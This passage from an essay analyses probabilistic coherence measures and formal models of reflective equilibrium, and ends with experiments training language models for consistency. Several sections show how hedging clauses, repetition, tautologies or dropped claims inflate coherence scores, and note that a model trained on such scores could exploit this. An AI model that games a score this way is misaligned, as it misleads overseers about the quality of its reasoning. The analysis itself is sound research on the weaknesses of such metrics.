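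A scorer also has to decide whose probabilities to use. Shogenji's ratio for two claims can't exceed 1 divided by the larger of their probabilities. If the scorer used the speaker's own credences, two claims held with 95% confidence could score at most 1.05, and firm convictions would look barely coherent. Philosophers therefore usually take the probabilities from background knowledge, before anyone has asserted the claims. That works for card games and medical tests, but philosophical claims have no agreed background probabilities, so the scorer would have to supply some, and the speaker could dispute them.

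### A shared escape clause

Suppose a speaker claims that crabs feel pain (A) and that crabs feel fear (B). Each claim has a probability of 0.2, and the probability that both are true is 0.1. The speaker then adds to each claim "unless there is no fact of the matter about what crabs feel". Call this possibility E, and assume it excludes both A and B. The claims become "A or E" and "B or E". If E has a probability of 0.6, the probability of each claim rises to 0.8, the probability that both are true rises to 0.7, and the probability that at least one is true rises to 0.9.

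| Probability of the clause | Shogenji | Overlap | Difference | Fitelson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 2.50 | 0.33 | 0.300 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.22 | 0.50 | 0.367 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 1.60 | 0.67 | 0.300 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.075 | 0.27 |

Overlap rises throughout because the clause adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator of the fraction, which moves it closer to 1. Shogenji's ratio falls throughout because the hedged claims are already probable, so neither can make the other much more probable.

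The difference measure and Fitelson's measure give lower scores with the large clause but higher scores with the small one. A small clause gives the claims another way to be true together while leaving them improbable enough to support each other. In this example, both scores return to their original values when the clause reaches 0.3 and fall below them only for larger clauses. A speaker who hedges moderately therefore scores higher on three of the four measures.

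People are more likely to hedge when their claims conflict. If B is instead "crabs feel nothing at all", which contradicts A, and each claim again has a probability of 0.2, Shogenji's ratio and overlap are both 0, the difference measure is −0.2, and Fitelson's measure is −1, its minimum. Adding a shared clause with a probability of 0.2 raises the four scores to 1.25, 0.33, 0.1 and 0.2. Shogenji's ratio fell with every hedge in the table, but here it rises above 1, so the pair counts as coherent even though the speaker has done nothing to settle what crabs feel.

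The trick works only if both claims have the same clause. If the speaker instead gives each original claim its own exception, and the two exceptions are mutually exclusive with a probability of 0.3 each, Shogenji's ratio drops from 2.5 to 0.4 and overlap drops from 0.33 to 0.11. Phrases like "other things being equal" are useful for this trick because a speaker can attach them to every claim and let them cover the same cases.

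A larger clause would push the contradictory pair back below neutral on three measures, but philosophers dispute whether it should. Roche discusses a murder with ten equally likely suspects, of whom eight have committed robbery, eight have committed pickpocketing, and six have done both. The claims "the murderer has committed robbery" and "the murderer has committed pickpocketing" each lower the other's probability slightly, from 0.8 to 0.75, so the pair falls below neutral on Shogenji's ratio (0.94), the difference measure (−0.05) and Fitelson's measure (−0.14). The philosopher Mark Siebel nevertheless judged the pair coherent, because most of the suspects have done both, and Roche agrees. Roche's own measure, the average of P(A | B) and P(B | A), gives the pair 0.75, well above a neutral point of 0.5.

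The two contradictory claims about crabs have these same probabilities when their shared clause has a probability of 0.6. Each claim is then 0.8 probable, both are true with probability 0.6, and at least one must be true. Any measure based only on probabilities gives both cases the same score, so anyone who follows Siebel's intuition must also call the hedged contradiction coherent.

*Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin 2023) argues against relying on overlap. In its example, Mr A is 90% likely to go to a party, and Ms B, who avoids him, is 60% likely to go if he does and 90% likely if he doesn't. In a second version, he is only 10% likely to go, and Ms B, who now enjoys his company, is 50% likely to go if he does and 10% likely if he doesn't. The claims that he attended and that she attended fit together better in the second version, yet their overlap is 0.55 in the first and 0.26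 in the second.

A proposed correction divides the overlap by what it would be if the claims were independent. This measure penalizes hedging the original claims about pain and fear, falling from 3 without a clause to 2.83 with a clause of probability 0.1 and 1.17 with one of probability 0.6. But for the contradictory claims, a clause of probability 0.2 raises it from 0 to 1.33, above its neutral point of 1. The corrected measure no longer rewards claims for merely being probable, but it still rewards hedging away a contradiction.

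### Tautologies, repetitions and missing claims

If the escape clause covers every remaining possibility, each claim can become a tautology, such as "crabs feel pain or they don't". Two tautologies each have probability 1, and so does their conjunction. Shogenji's ratio is then 1 and the difference measure is 0, which are their neutral values. The overlap measure is 1, its maximum. Fitelson's measure is also at its maximum of 1, because tautologies entail each other.

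The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets such cases aside as uninteresting because tautologies aren't a significant part of what anyone believes. That is reasonable in a theory of human belief, but a developer who trains a model on the score can't assume the same of the model. The model can also score well with claims that are merely very probable. Two unrelated claims with probabilities of 0.95 each, such as that a certain train will run and that a certain shop will open, have an overlap of 0.90.

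Olsson suggested that overlap and Shogenji's ratio measure different things. Two witnesses who both name John as the culprit agree completely, and so do two who both say that it was John, Paul or Mary, so overlap is 1 in both cases. Shogenji's ratio is higher for the first pair because it measures how striking the agreement is. This sensitivity to content helps the ratio resist vacuity, but it also lets a speaker raise the score by repeating a claim in different words. If n versions of a claim A are counted as separate claims, the ratio is 1/P(A)^(n−1), so a claim with a probability of 0.2 that appears five times scores 625.

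A scorer can remove plain repetitions, but the scores also depend on how we divide a view into claims, as Moretti and Akiba show in *Probabilistic Measures of Coherence and the Problem of Belief Individuation*. Someone who asserts "crabs feel pain" and "crabs feel fear" has the same commitments as someone who asserts "crabs feel pain" and "crabs feel pain and fear". With the original probabilities, the second wording raises Shogenji's ratio from 2.5 to 5, overlap from 0.33 to 0.5, the difference measure from 0.3 to 0.6, and Fitelson's measure from 0.6 to 0.9.

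Support measures do better than violation measures at penalizing some omissions. Adding a claim C to A and B multiplies Shogenji's ratio by P(C | A and B) / P(C), so the ratio rises if A and B together support C, and withdrawing C would lower it again. Suppose 50 of 100 animals are birds, 50 live on the ground, and the only animal in both groups is a penguin. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety lives on the ground" then have a ratio of 0.04, because each makes the other unlikely. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" explains how both can be true and raises the ratio to 4. It also raises the difference measure from −0.48 to about 0.26 and Fitelson's measure from −0.96 to 0.45.

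Overlap stays at 0.01. An extra claim can't make the conjunction more probable or the disjunction less probable, so adding one never raises the overlap and dropping one never lowers it. Versions that average over subsets avoid this fault. None of these measures gives a useful score to someone who asserts only one claim, since there is no other claim to support it.

### An improbable consequence

Let T be the principle that we should always do what saves the most lives, with a background probability of 0.05. T entails that a rescue boat should head for the island with five people instead of the island with one, which we can give a probability of 0.9. T also entails that the surgeon should kill the patient, which we can give 0.1. If T entails a consequence E, then "T and E" is true whenever T is, and "T or E" is true whenever E is. Shogenji's ratio therefore simplifies to 1/P(E), and overlap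 simplifies to P(T)/P(E). Both increase as E becomes less probable.

| Claims | Shogenji | Overlap | Difference | Fitelson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and the verdict on the boat | 1.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| T and the verdict on the surgeon | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Neither T nor the verdict on the surgeon | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

All four measures score the principle higher when it is paired with its absurd consequence than when it is paired with its sensible one. This is because nearly everybody accepts the sensible verdict about the boat, so it gives little support to this principle over its rivals. The absurd verdict about the surgeon would support the principle strongly if we had grounds to accept that verdict.

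Rewarding a theory for improbable consequences makes sense in science when those consequences are observed. Poisson's bright spot strongly supported Fresnel's theory because Arago observed it and it had seemed so unlikely beforehand. The measures take only probabilities as input, so they give the same score whether someone has observed a consequence E or has accepted it only to save the theory T.

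A person who faces the surgeon case chooses between the views in the last two rows. Shogenji's ratio, the difference measure and Fitelson's measure are all higher for biting the bullet, while overlap is higher for rejecting both claims. In general, if T and E differ in probability and their probabilities add up to less than 1, Shogenji's ratio is higher for accepting both and overlap is higher for rejecting both.

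The overlap measure gives the right verdict in the surgeon case, but for a poor reason. The denials of two improbable claims are both probable, so they are usually true together, whatever the claims are about. The measure would equally have favored rejecting both Fresnel's theory and the bright spot.

### Coherence as a guide to truth

These rewards would matter less if more coherent views were generally more likely to be true. Philosophers have studied whether they are by treating claims as reports from witnesses. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) and two independent witnesses assert it. If each is twice as likely to assert it when it is true as when it is false, the two reports multiply the odds by 4, and the probability rises to 0.5. If each is equally likely to assert it either way, the odds don't change, even though the reports agree. Coherence can therefore strengthen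 credibility the witnesses already have, but on these assumptions it can't create any.

Bovens and Hartmann go further in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (2006). They assume that the witnesses are independent, equally reliable and better than chance. They define x as the probability of a report if the claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true. Each false claim therefore makes the reports x times as likely as they would be if that claim were true. If a_i is the prior probability that exactly i of the n claims are false, the probability that all are true, given the reports, is a_0 / (a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x² + … + a_n xⁿ). They compare two sets of three claims.

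| Set | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true if x = 0.1 | All true if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The second set is more likely to be true when the witnesses are reliable, and the first is when they are less reliable. A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, not on who reports them, so it must rank the two sets the same way at every level of reliability. Whichever set it ranks higher will be less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability.

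The result shows that four assumptions can't all hold: that coherence applies to sets of any size, that it depends only on the probabilities of the claims, that any two sets can be ranked by it, and that the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true if everything else is equal, including the witnesses' reliability and the prior probability of the whole set. The conflict arises only with three or more claims, since Bovens and Hartmann find that the assumptions are compatible for pairs.

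Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who say the same thing. We are unsure how reliable they are, and their agreement can change our estimate of their reliability. Two witnesses are unlikely to agree on an improbable claim by chance, so their agreement makes them more credible, but the claim also starts from a lower probability. Olsson shows that for any measure that doesn't give all such cases the same score, we can choose the initial probability of reliability so that the more coherent case is less likely to be true. Unlike Bovens and Hartmann, he lets the claim's prior probability vary between cases, so critics can object that he hasn't held everything else equal.

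Some replies challenge the assumptions. Michael Huemer rejects the standard definition of independence, and he and others have questioned what should be held equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that each further condition makes it easier for coherence to indicate truth, until the claim that it does becomes true by definition. *Coherentism*, a chapter skeptical of the whole debate, holds that coherence isn't a probabilistic notion.

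In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann themselves give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked. They compare how much the reports raise our confidence in a set with how much perfectly agreeing reports would have raised it. One set counts as more coherent than another only if it scores at least as high on this comparison at every level of reliability. This avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't stop hedging. If we measure each increase in confidence as the new probability divided by the old, the original claims about pain and fear score 0.86 at x = 0.1 and 0.87 at x = 0.5. With the clause of 0.6 they score 0.98 and 0.94, and the hedged pair also scores higher at every other level of reliability.

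Other philosophers accept the results and look for a weaker link to truth. Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, treats coherence as a rule of thumb. In computer simulations, on almost all established measures of coherence, the more coherent of two sets was usually also the more probable. Dietrich and Moretti (2005), in *On coherent sets and the transmission of confirmation*, prove that evidence for one hypothesis also confirms others that are coherent enough with it on measures such as Olsson's or Fitelson's. Hartmann and Trpin report that their own measure tracks truth better than its rivals.

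Like the link between consistency and accuracy, these findings offer little protection once a speaker tries to raise their coherence score. Dietrich and Moretti's result also requires evidence for at least one hypothesis, which coherence doesn't provide. These models also assume independent witnesses, but one person's intuitions may all come from the same theory, and a language model's answers all come from the same training.

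Even a coherence measure that tracked truth perfectly would not discourage hedging, because hedging makes claims more likely to be true. The original claims about crabs have a 10% chance of both being true, and adding the hedging clause, which has a probability of 60%, raises that to 70%.

The table below compares the five main measures on the three moves. The entries for escape clauses and bullet-biting are for the worked examples, and other probabilities can give different results.

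| Measure | Dropping a claim | Shared clause, supporting claims | Shared clause, contradictory claims | Accepting T and an absurd E instead of rejecting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch-book profit | Never penalized | No effect on lawful credences | Removes any violation | No preference |
| Shogenji | Penalized if the other claims support it | Penalized | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Overlap | Never penalized | Rewarded | Rewarded | Penalized |
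| Difference | Penalized if it ties the others together | Small clause rewarded, large one penalized | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Fitelson | Penalized if it ties the others together | Small clause rewarded, large one penalized | Rewarded | Rewarded |

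## What models of reflective equilibrium reward

Reflective equilibrium is a method for revising a view, whereas the probabilistic measures score a view as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Several researchers have built formal models of it that score every possible revision, so we can calculate which revision each model scores highest for someone facing the surgeon case.

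### Sorting claims into accepted and rejected

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) treats coherence as a problem of sorting a set of claims into those we accept and those we reject. A positive link connects two claims that fit together, for example because one implies or explains the other, and we satisfy it by accepting both or rejecting both. A negative link connects two claims that conflict, and we satisfy it by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each link has a weight, and the score is the total weight of the links we satisfy.

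If we reject every claim, we satisfy all the positive links among them. In a set without conflicts, believing nothing would therefore get the highest possible score. Thagard and Verbeurgt guard against this by giving some claims priority. In science these are the results of observation and experiment, which start with an advantage but can still be rejected if they fit badly with everything else. We can represent the advantage as an extra positive link, called a data link, between each such claim and a fixed point that everyone accepts.

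Let U be the principle that we should always do what saves the most lives. The verdict V, that a rescue boat should head for the island with five people, fits U. The verdict W, that the surgeon should not kill the patient, conflicts with U. The model handles only conflicts between two claims, so we take the medical facts as given. The links from U to V and from U to W each have weight 1, and V and W each have a data link of weight d.

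| Claims accepted | Score | Score if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| U and V (bites the bullet) | 2 + d | 2.5 |
| W only | 2 + d | 2.5 |
| V and W (drops the principle) | 1 + 2d | 2.0 |
| All three | 1 + 2d | 2.0 |
| None | 1 | 1.0 |

Biting the bullet scores higher than dropping the principle when d is below 1. It ties with the odd option of accepting only W, because someone who rejects U can satisfy the link between U and V by also rejecting V, the sensible verdict about the boat. Giving V's data link slightly more weight would break this tie in favor of biting the bullet. When d is above 1, dropping the principle ties with accepting all three claims, even though two of them contradict each other. Thagard and Verbeurgt treat the links as desirable rather than strictly required, so accepting a contradiction lowers the score only by the weight of one link.

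Adding easy cases makes biting the bullet more attractive. Suppose U also fits nine other uncontroversial verdicts, each with the same links as V. Dropping U would now break ten positive links, so it is never the best option if contradictions are allowed. Biting the bullet is best if d is below 1, and accepting everything is best if d is above 1. If we forbid contradictions, we keep W only when d is above 10.

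The model does better if we add a fourth claim to the original three. The new claim, R, is that we should save the most lives unless this requires using someone's body. R fits both V and W but conflicts with U. Accepting R, V and W now scores 4 + 2d, while biting the bullet scores 4 + d, so the first option wins for any d above zero. But the model only sorts the claims we give it, so somebody has to think of R first.

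To compare sets of different sizes, a scorer has to divide each total by something. The best possible total would be ideal, but it is hard to find. A hundred claims can be sorted into accepted and rejected in about 10^30 ways, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the general problem belongs to a class with no known efficient exact method. They therefore suggest dividing by the total weight of all the links. With d at 0.5, biting the bullet then scores 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83. Someone who hedges U until it no longer conflicts with W removes the negative link, accepts all three claims and scores 1. Someone who leaves W off the list also scores 1.

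### Principles and judgements as separate parts

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) models a person's theory separately from their commitments. The model starts from N sentences about a topic, their negations, and a fixed list of which sentences imply which. The commitments are the sentences the person accepts. They may conflict indirectly, but they never include both a sentence and its negation. The theory is a consistent set of principles, which are also drawn from the N sentences and their negations. Its content is everything that follows from the principles, including the principles themselves.

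The model scores the combination on three measures:

- Account measures how closely the commitments match the theory's content. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point. Each sentence that the theory implies, but on which the person has no view, costs 0.3. If these penalties add up to D, account is 1 − (D/N)².
- Systematicity rewards theories that derive a lot from a little. With p principles and c sentences in the content, it is 1 − ((p − 1)/c)². An empty theory gets 0.
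- Faithfulness measures how much of the starting point survives. If the person has dropped or reversed k of their initial commitments, it is 1 − (k/N)². New commitments cost nothing.

The total score is a weighted average of the three. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues use weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

To reach equilibrium, the person chooses the theory that scores highest with their initial commitments, then the commitments that score highest with that theory, then a new theory, and so on until neither step changes anything. They break ties at random. No step can lower the score, so the process always ends. But each step changes only the theory or only the commitments, so the process may miss the global optimum, the combination of the two that scores highest overall.

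One of their examples has two rival principles and five verdicts. The first principle implies verdicts 1, 2 and 3 and rules out verdict 4. The second implies verdicts 3, 4 and 5 and rules out verdict 2. The five verdicts are consistent with each other, and the person begins by accepting all of them and neither principle.

In the first step, the person adopts a theory made up of the second principle and verdict 1. (The random draw could equally have picked the first principle and verdict 5.) They then accept the second principle as a commitment and reverse verdict 2, which it rules out. Next they remove verdict 1 from the theory, because a theory with one principle is more systematic. Finally they give up verdict 1 as a commitment, because the theory no longer supports it. By our calculation, the score is 0.970 after the first step and rises to 0.987, 0.991 and 0.992 over the next three.

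The person began with five consistent judgements, then reversed one and abandoned another to get a simple theory. If they had kept all five and listed them as their theory, they would have scored only 0.820. Beisbart and colleagues consider this outcome plausible, and in science it often would be. But the model would lead to the same revision if verdict 2 were that we may not kill people for their organs.

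### The surgeon case in the model

Five sentences are enough to represent the surgeon case. Two are the principles U and R. The other three are verdicts that the boat should head for the five people, that a hospital should use a scarce drug to save five patients instead of one, and that the surgeon should not kill the patient. Both principles imply the first two verdicts. R also implies the third, which U contradicts. The person starts out accepting U and all three verdicts. The table gives our calculations for six views they could end up holding, using the example weights. In each case, the person also accepts whatever the view implies, such as the rejection of U.

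| Final view | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, so the surgeon should kill the patient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| R, so the surgeon should not | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| Only that the surgeon should not | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.964 |
| Only that the boat should not head for the five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.936 |
| All three verdicts, listed as the theory | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.859 |
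| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.386 |

Biting the bullet and refining the principle tie for first place because each gives up one initial commitment and leaves a single principle that implies everything else the person accepts. The adjustment process would therefore choose at random between killing the patient and sparing them. If two principles were needed to imply what R implies, the refined view would be slightly less systematic, and biting the bullet would rank first alone.

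The model also scores reversing a judgement slightly higher than suspending it. Someone who adopts U and has no view about the surgeon scores 0.995, just below the 0.996 for saying that the surgeon should kill. Dropping a commitment lowers faithfulness as much as reversing it does, but account deducts 0.3 points for having no view on something the theory settles. Someone who adopts U and still says that the killing is wrong scores 0.986.

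That deduction encourages people to accept the consequences of their theories, which a consistency score never does, but it doesn't encourage them to adopt theories with many consequences. A theory with one principle has a systematicity of 1 even if nothing follows from it except the principle itself. A person who starts with a single isolated judgement, makes it their whole theory and stops there gets a perfect score. If the judgement also follows from a theory with many consequences, they could adopt that theory instead, but their score would still be 1.

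At these weights, abandoning initial judgements lowers the score only slightly, because faithfulness makes up just a tenth of it. The person in the fourth row gave up everything they started with and accepts a view about the boat that most people would find perverse. They still score higher than the person in the fifth row, who gave up only the principle and kept three sensible verdicts.

Hedging does worse here than in Thagard and Verbeurgt's model. A principle that holds only "other things being equal" implies none of the verdicts, so it cannot account for them. Someone who hedges must either add the verdicts as extra principles, which lowers systematicity, or leave them unexplained, which lowers account. They can avoid both penalties by giving up the verdicts too and keeping only the hedged principle, because a theory with one principle counts as perfectly systematic however little it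 implies.

### Half a million simulated inquiries

Such small examples can't show how often the process ends in a trivial view. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran the model in 576,000 set-ups. They generated 200 random networks of implications, each with six to nine sentences and their negations, and combined them with random initial commitments and 36 sets of weights. They also tested three variants of the model. One removes the squares from the formulas, so that penalties grow linearly. The other two are the original and linear versions, restricted to changing one sentence at a time.

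In the original model, 76% of the end states were global optima. When the simulated person could change only one sentence at a time, 33% were. People revise their views piecemeal, so the lower figure is probably closer to what the method would achieve in practice. Even the original model reached only 49% of all the global optima.

About 55% of the random initial commitments were consistent. According to the report's *Summary*, the share of consistent end states was satisfactorily high in all four variants. Full equilibria, which are global optima where the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else, were rather uncommon. Trivial end states, with a single commitment and a one-principle theory, were very rare in the original model. They were more common in the linear variants, and tended to get rarer as the number of sentences grew.

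The surgeon table suggests why trivial views rarely win. Someone who starts with several judgements loses faithfulness by retreating to one of them, and can often find a principle that preserves more. This protection depends on starting with several judgements. The simulations assigned initial commitments at random, but a speaker who chooses their own can start with a single judgement and lose no faithfulness.

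Freivogel and Cacean proved that in the linear variants, the optimum depends on whether account or faithfulness has the greater weight. If account does, the commitments always end up matching the theory exactly. If faithfulness does, the person never gives up an initial commitment, even when it contradicts another. The original model behaves the same way in the surgeon example. Tolerating the conflict between U and the verdict about the surgeon lowers the score by 1/25 of the weight of account, while reversing the verdict lowers it by 1/25 of the weight of faithfulness. A person who gives faithfulness the greater weight should therefore keep all four initial commitments despite the contradiction.

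A heavy weight on systematicity makes the model less decisive. The original model had an average of 27 global optima per set-up when systematicity was weighted at 0.8 and account and faithfulness at 0.1 each, but only two when faithfulness was weighted at 0.8 and the others at 0.1 each. The *Introduction* to the report points out that if faithfulness has no weight, every theory with a single principle is optimal, provided that the person accepts exactly what follows from it. The view that the boat should not head for the five people would then be as good as any other.

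These networks were much smaller than real debates. One reconstruction of a paper by Judith Jarvis Thomson on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences, which allow about 850 billion sets of commitments. The original process would have to consider all of them every time it revised the commitments. Freivogel and Cacean warn that their results are not a solid basis for conclusions about larger cases.

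### Does the method change people's minds enough?

Critics of reflective equilibrium often complain that it is too conservative, since people can make their prejudices coherent with minor changes. Freivogel tested this complaint in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* by comparing the model with two simple procedures that change as little as possible. One finds the smallest set of principles that implies the initial commitments and then accepts exactly what those principles imply. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random.

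The comparison covered 11,250 set-ups and two sets of weights. With one set of weights, the model stayed closer to the starting point than the first procedure and preserved more inconsistencies than the second. With the other, it did better on both counts and produced simpler theories. Weights that favored account and systematicity generally did well, and Freivogel concludes that the method isn't too conservative if we stress such theoretical virtues.

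This answers the complaint about conservatism but makes the opposite worry more serious. The simulated sentences have no subject matter, so the test measures how far people move and how simple their theories become, not whether they move in the right direction. Weights that help someone discard a prejudice also help them discard the judgement that killing the patient is wrong. The example weights, which give account and systematicity 90% of the total, have the second effect whenever the random draw selects U.

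### Requiring an answer to every question

In *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium*, Dellsén (2024) tries to rule out silence differently. The model distinguishes credences from acceptance, which is a policy of using a claim as a premise. For example, someone might accept a theory for the purpose of understanding ethics without being confident that it is true.

If we accept every claim whose probability exceeds some threshold, as we should for belief on Easwaran's scoring, we might have to accept each verdict of utilitarianism without accepting utilitarianism itself. We would then be like the author who believes each claim in her book but not all of them together. If we instead accept the most probable theory, we will usually accept the one with the least content.

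Dellsén's solution is to compare only comprehensive theories. A theory is comprehensive if it settles every question a person has about a topic, by implying either the truth or the falsity of each possible answer. A person is in reflective equilibrium if their credences obey the laws of probability and they accept all and only what follows from the comprehensive theory they consider most probable. Everything they accept then follows from one consistent theory, so they never contradict themselves. A vague or hedged theory leaves questions open, so it is excluded from the comparison, however safe it is.

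This requirement makes it easier to bite bullets. Suppose four comprehensive theories answer all of someone's questions about the surgeon, the trolley and the loop. The person has a credence of 0.30 in the utilitarian theory, which implies that the surgeon should kill the patient. They have credences of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 in the other three, which disagree about the trolley or the loop but all forbid the killing. The utilitarian theory is the most probable, so the person should accept that the surgeon should kill the patient, although their credence that this is wrong is 0.70.

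Dellsén regards this kind of result as a strength, since people who bite a bullet can admit that they find the consequence improbable. Leaving their credence unchanged is more honest than raising it to fit a theory, but they will still use the consequence as a premise when they reason.

The result also depends on which questions the person asks. If they ask only about the surgeon, there are two comprehensive answers, and the one that forbids the killing is more probable, by 0.70 to 0.30. If they also ask about the trolley and the loop, its support is split among three theories. Dellsén offers an optional rule that would help, under which someone may accept a claim only if the best theory is much more probable than the best theory that denies the claim. A lead of 0.30 over 0.25 would probably not be enough, so the person would accept nothing about the surgeon.

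Someone can still avoid taking positions in two other ways. The first is to give every comprehensive theory the same credence. No theory is then more probable than the rest, so under the model they should accept none. Dellsén mentions that we could let such a person accept whatever the tied theories have in common, but if every possible combination of answers is tied, the theories share only trivial truths. The second way is to have few questions, because a theory has to answer only the person's own questions. A tester could prevent the second by supplying the questions, but not the first, because someone can consider every question and still give all the theories the same credence.

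### Choosing the weights

We can rule out giving zero weight to faithfulness, systematicity or account without deciding which judgements to trust, because each choice defeats the purpose of the method. Without faithfulness, any single principle will do. Without systematicity, any consistent set of initial judgements, including the murderous view that Kelly and McGrath described, is optimal as soon as the person lists them as their theory. Without account, the theory need not have any connection with the judgements it is meant to explain.

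That leaves a wide range, and Beisbart and colleagues outline several ways to choose within it. Researchers could look for the weights that give the most plausible results and declare them part of the method. In ethics, however, nobody can judge whether a result is plausible without already having an opinion about cases like the surgeon's. The weights could also vary with the topic, which raises the same difficulty for each topic. Or each person could set their own, but Beisbart and colleagues concede that the method might then seem quite arbitrary. Someone who wants a particular conclusion could choose weights that deliver it.

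Some conclusions don't depend on the exact weights. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several sets of weights have the same global optima, every mixture of those weights has them too. A researcher can therefore test the extremes of a reasonable range and, if their optima match, be sure about everything in between. In the surgeon case, the same two views tie for first place whenever account outweighs faithfulness and all three weights are positive, but this robust result doesn't settle whether to kill the patient.

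To break the tie, we would have to weight individual judgements. Beisbart and colleagues left weights out for simplicity but say they would be straightforward to add. If giving up the verdict about the surgeon reduces faithfulness more than giving up U does, the model favours the refined principle. If it reduces faithfulness less, the model favours keeping U and biting the bullet. We have to make the same decision about the data links in Thagard and Verbeurgt's model. In both models, the formula derives a recommendation from how much we trust the principle relative to the verdict, which we have to decide ourselves.

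Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, reply that we shouldn't expect a general theory of justification to supply it. They compare reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it but doesn't specify which processes are reliable. On their account, separate background theories determine when intuition, memory or perception deserves trust, and we justify those theories by reflective equilibrium too. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, similarly argues that we have to select and weight theoretical virtues in light of the aims of the inquiry.

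This division of labor is reasonable for philosophers, who can argue about the background theories as they go, but it is less helpful to someone who wants an automatic score. Peter Singer's evolutionary explanation of our reactions to close-range violence is one such theory. A scorer who accepts it will give the verdict about the surgeon little weight, while one who rejects it may give the verdict more weight than any principle. The two will rank the same views differently without either misapplying the model.

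Developers could try to calibrate the weights on questions that have since been settled. Thagard has applied a related program, ECHO, to more than a dozen cases from the history of science and the law, and developers could search for weights that select the theories later evidence confirmed. But to use those weights in ethics, we would have to assume that moral judgements deserve the same priority as scientific observations, which deserve it because the world partly causes them. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that the problem is more serious for ethics, where it is not obvious what would justify judgements such as "we may eat some animals but not people".

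## What happens when language models are trained for consistency

A developer can select for consistency without training the model, by trying many prompts and keeping the one that produces the most consistent answers. If the prompts that produce the most consistent answers also tend to produce the best reasoning, training a model to be consistent might improve its reasoning too.

### Choosing the most consistent prompt

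Oesterheld tested this with LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated arguments that makes up most of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. He had models reword arguments slightly and approved 398 of the rewordings by hand. He measured a model's inconsistency by how much its average rating of an argument changed with the wording, using 20 to 40 ratings of each version. He measured its judging error by how often it ranked a pair of arguments differently from the experts, giving some pairs more weight than others.

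Across 32 models with the same prompt, the correlation between inconsistency and judging error was 0.38, so the more consistent models tended to judge better. If we include one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that was about ten times as inconsistent as any other model, the correlation falls to 0.19, which could easily be chance. General ability may explain some of the correlation, since stronger models do better on LMCA and may also handle rewordings better for unrelated reasons. But GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

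Oesterheld considers his next test more important because it varied things a developer can easily change. He ran GPT-5 Nano with 116 random combinations of instructions, examples and temperature. The correlation between inconsistency and judging error was 0.24, which is unlikely to be chance but means that inconsistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in error. The true correlation may be stronger, because the measurements were so noisy that the margins of error of nearly all the combinations overlapped. With Haiku 3, an older Anthropic model, the correlation across 105 combinations was only 0.03, and Anthropic retired the model before he could collect more data.

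Some of the random prompts contained only examples of arguments with very low ratings, which could lead a model to rate everything low. Oesterheld's correction matters here because it divides the squared difference by the variance of the model's ratings. Suppose a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 and typically change by 0.1 when the wording changes. Its score is 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. If the model squeezes all its ratings into a tenth of the range, the squared difference and the variance both shrink by a factor of 100, so the score is still 0.25. The score should not change, because the model can still rank every argument correctly.

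Extreme ratings can defeat the correction. Suppose half of the arguments contain an example, and a model rates those 1 and the rest 0. The variance of its ratings is 0.25, the highest possible. Slight rewording almost never adds or removes an example, so the model is almost perfectly consistent, even though its ratings don't depend on the quality of the arguments.

### Penalizing a guaranteed profit

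Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained models to avoid Dutch books. The penalty is the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting on two statements at a time. For a claim and its negation, this is |p(A) + p(not A) − 1|/2. For one claim in two formats, such as a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English, it is half the difference between the two credences. The statements were simple, about things such as capital cities, mountain heights and people's ages, and some concerned invented people or places.

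The first training experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. In one condition, the model was trained only to answer factual questions correctly. In the other, it was trained on the same data with the penalty added. Dragonevskiy ran each condition four times with different random seeds and tested the models on new statements. The last row of the table covers questions that require a chain of inferences, such as whether A is taller than C if A is taller than B and B is taller than C.

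| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit, claim and negation | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Guaranteed profit, two formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on chains of inference | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

The penalty almost eliminated incoherence between claims and their negations, but accuracy differed sharply between runs, which the average doesn't show. One run succeeded completely, with a profit of 0.006 and accuracy of 85.5% on facts and 97.5% on chains. In two others, accuracy on chains fell to chance.

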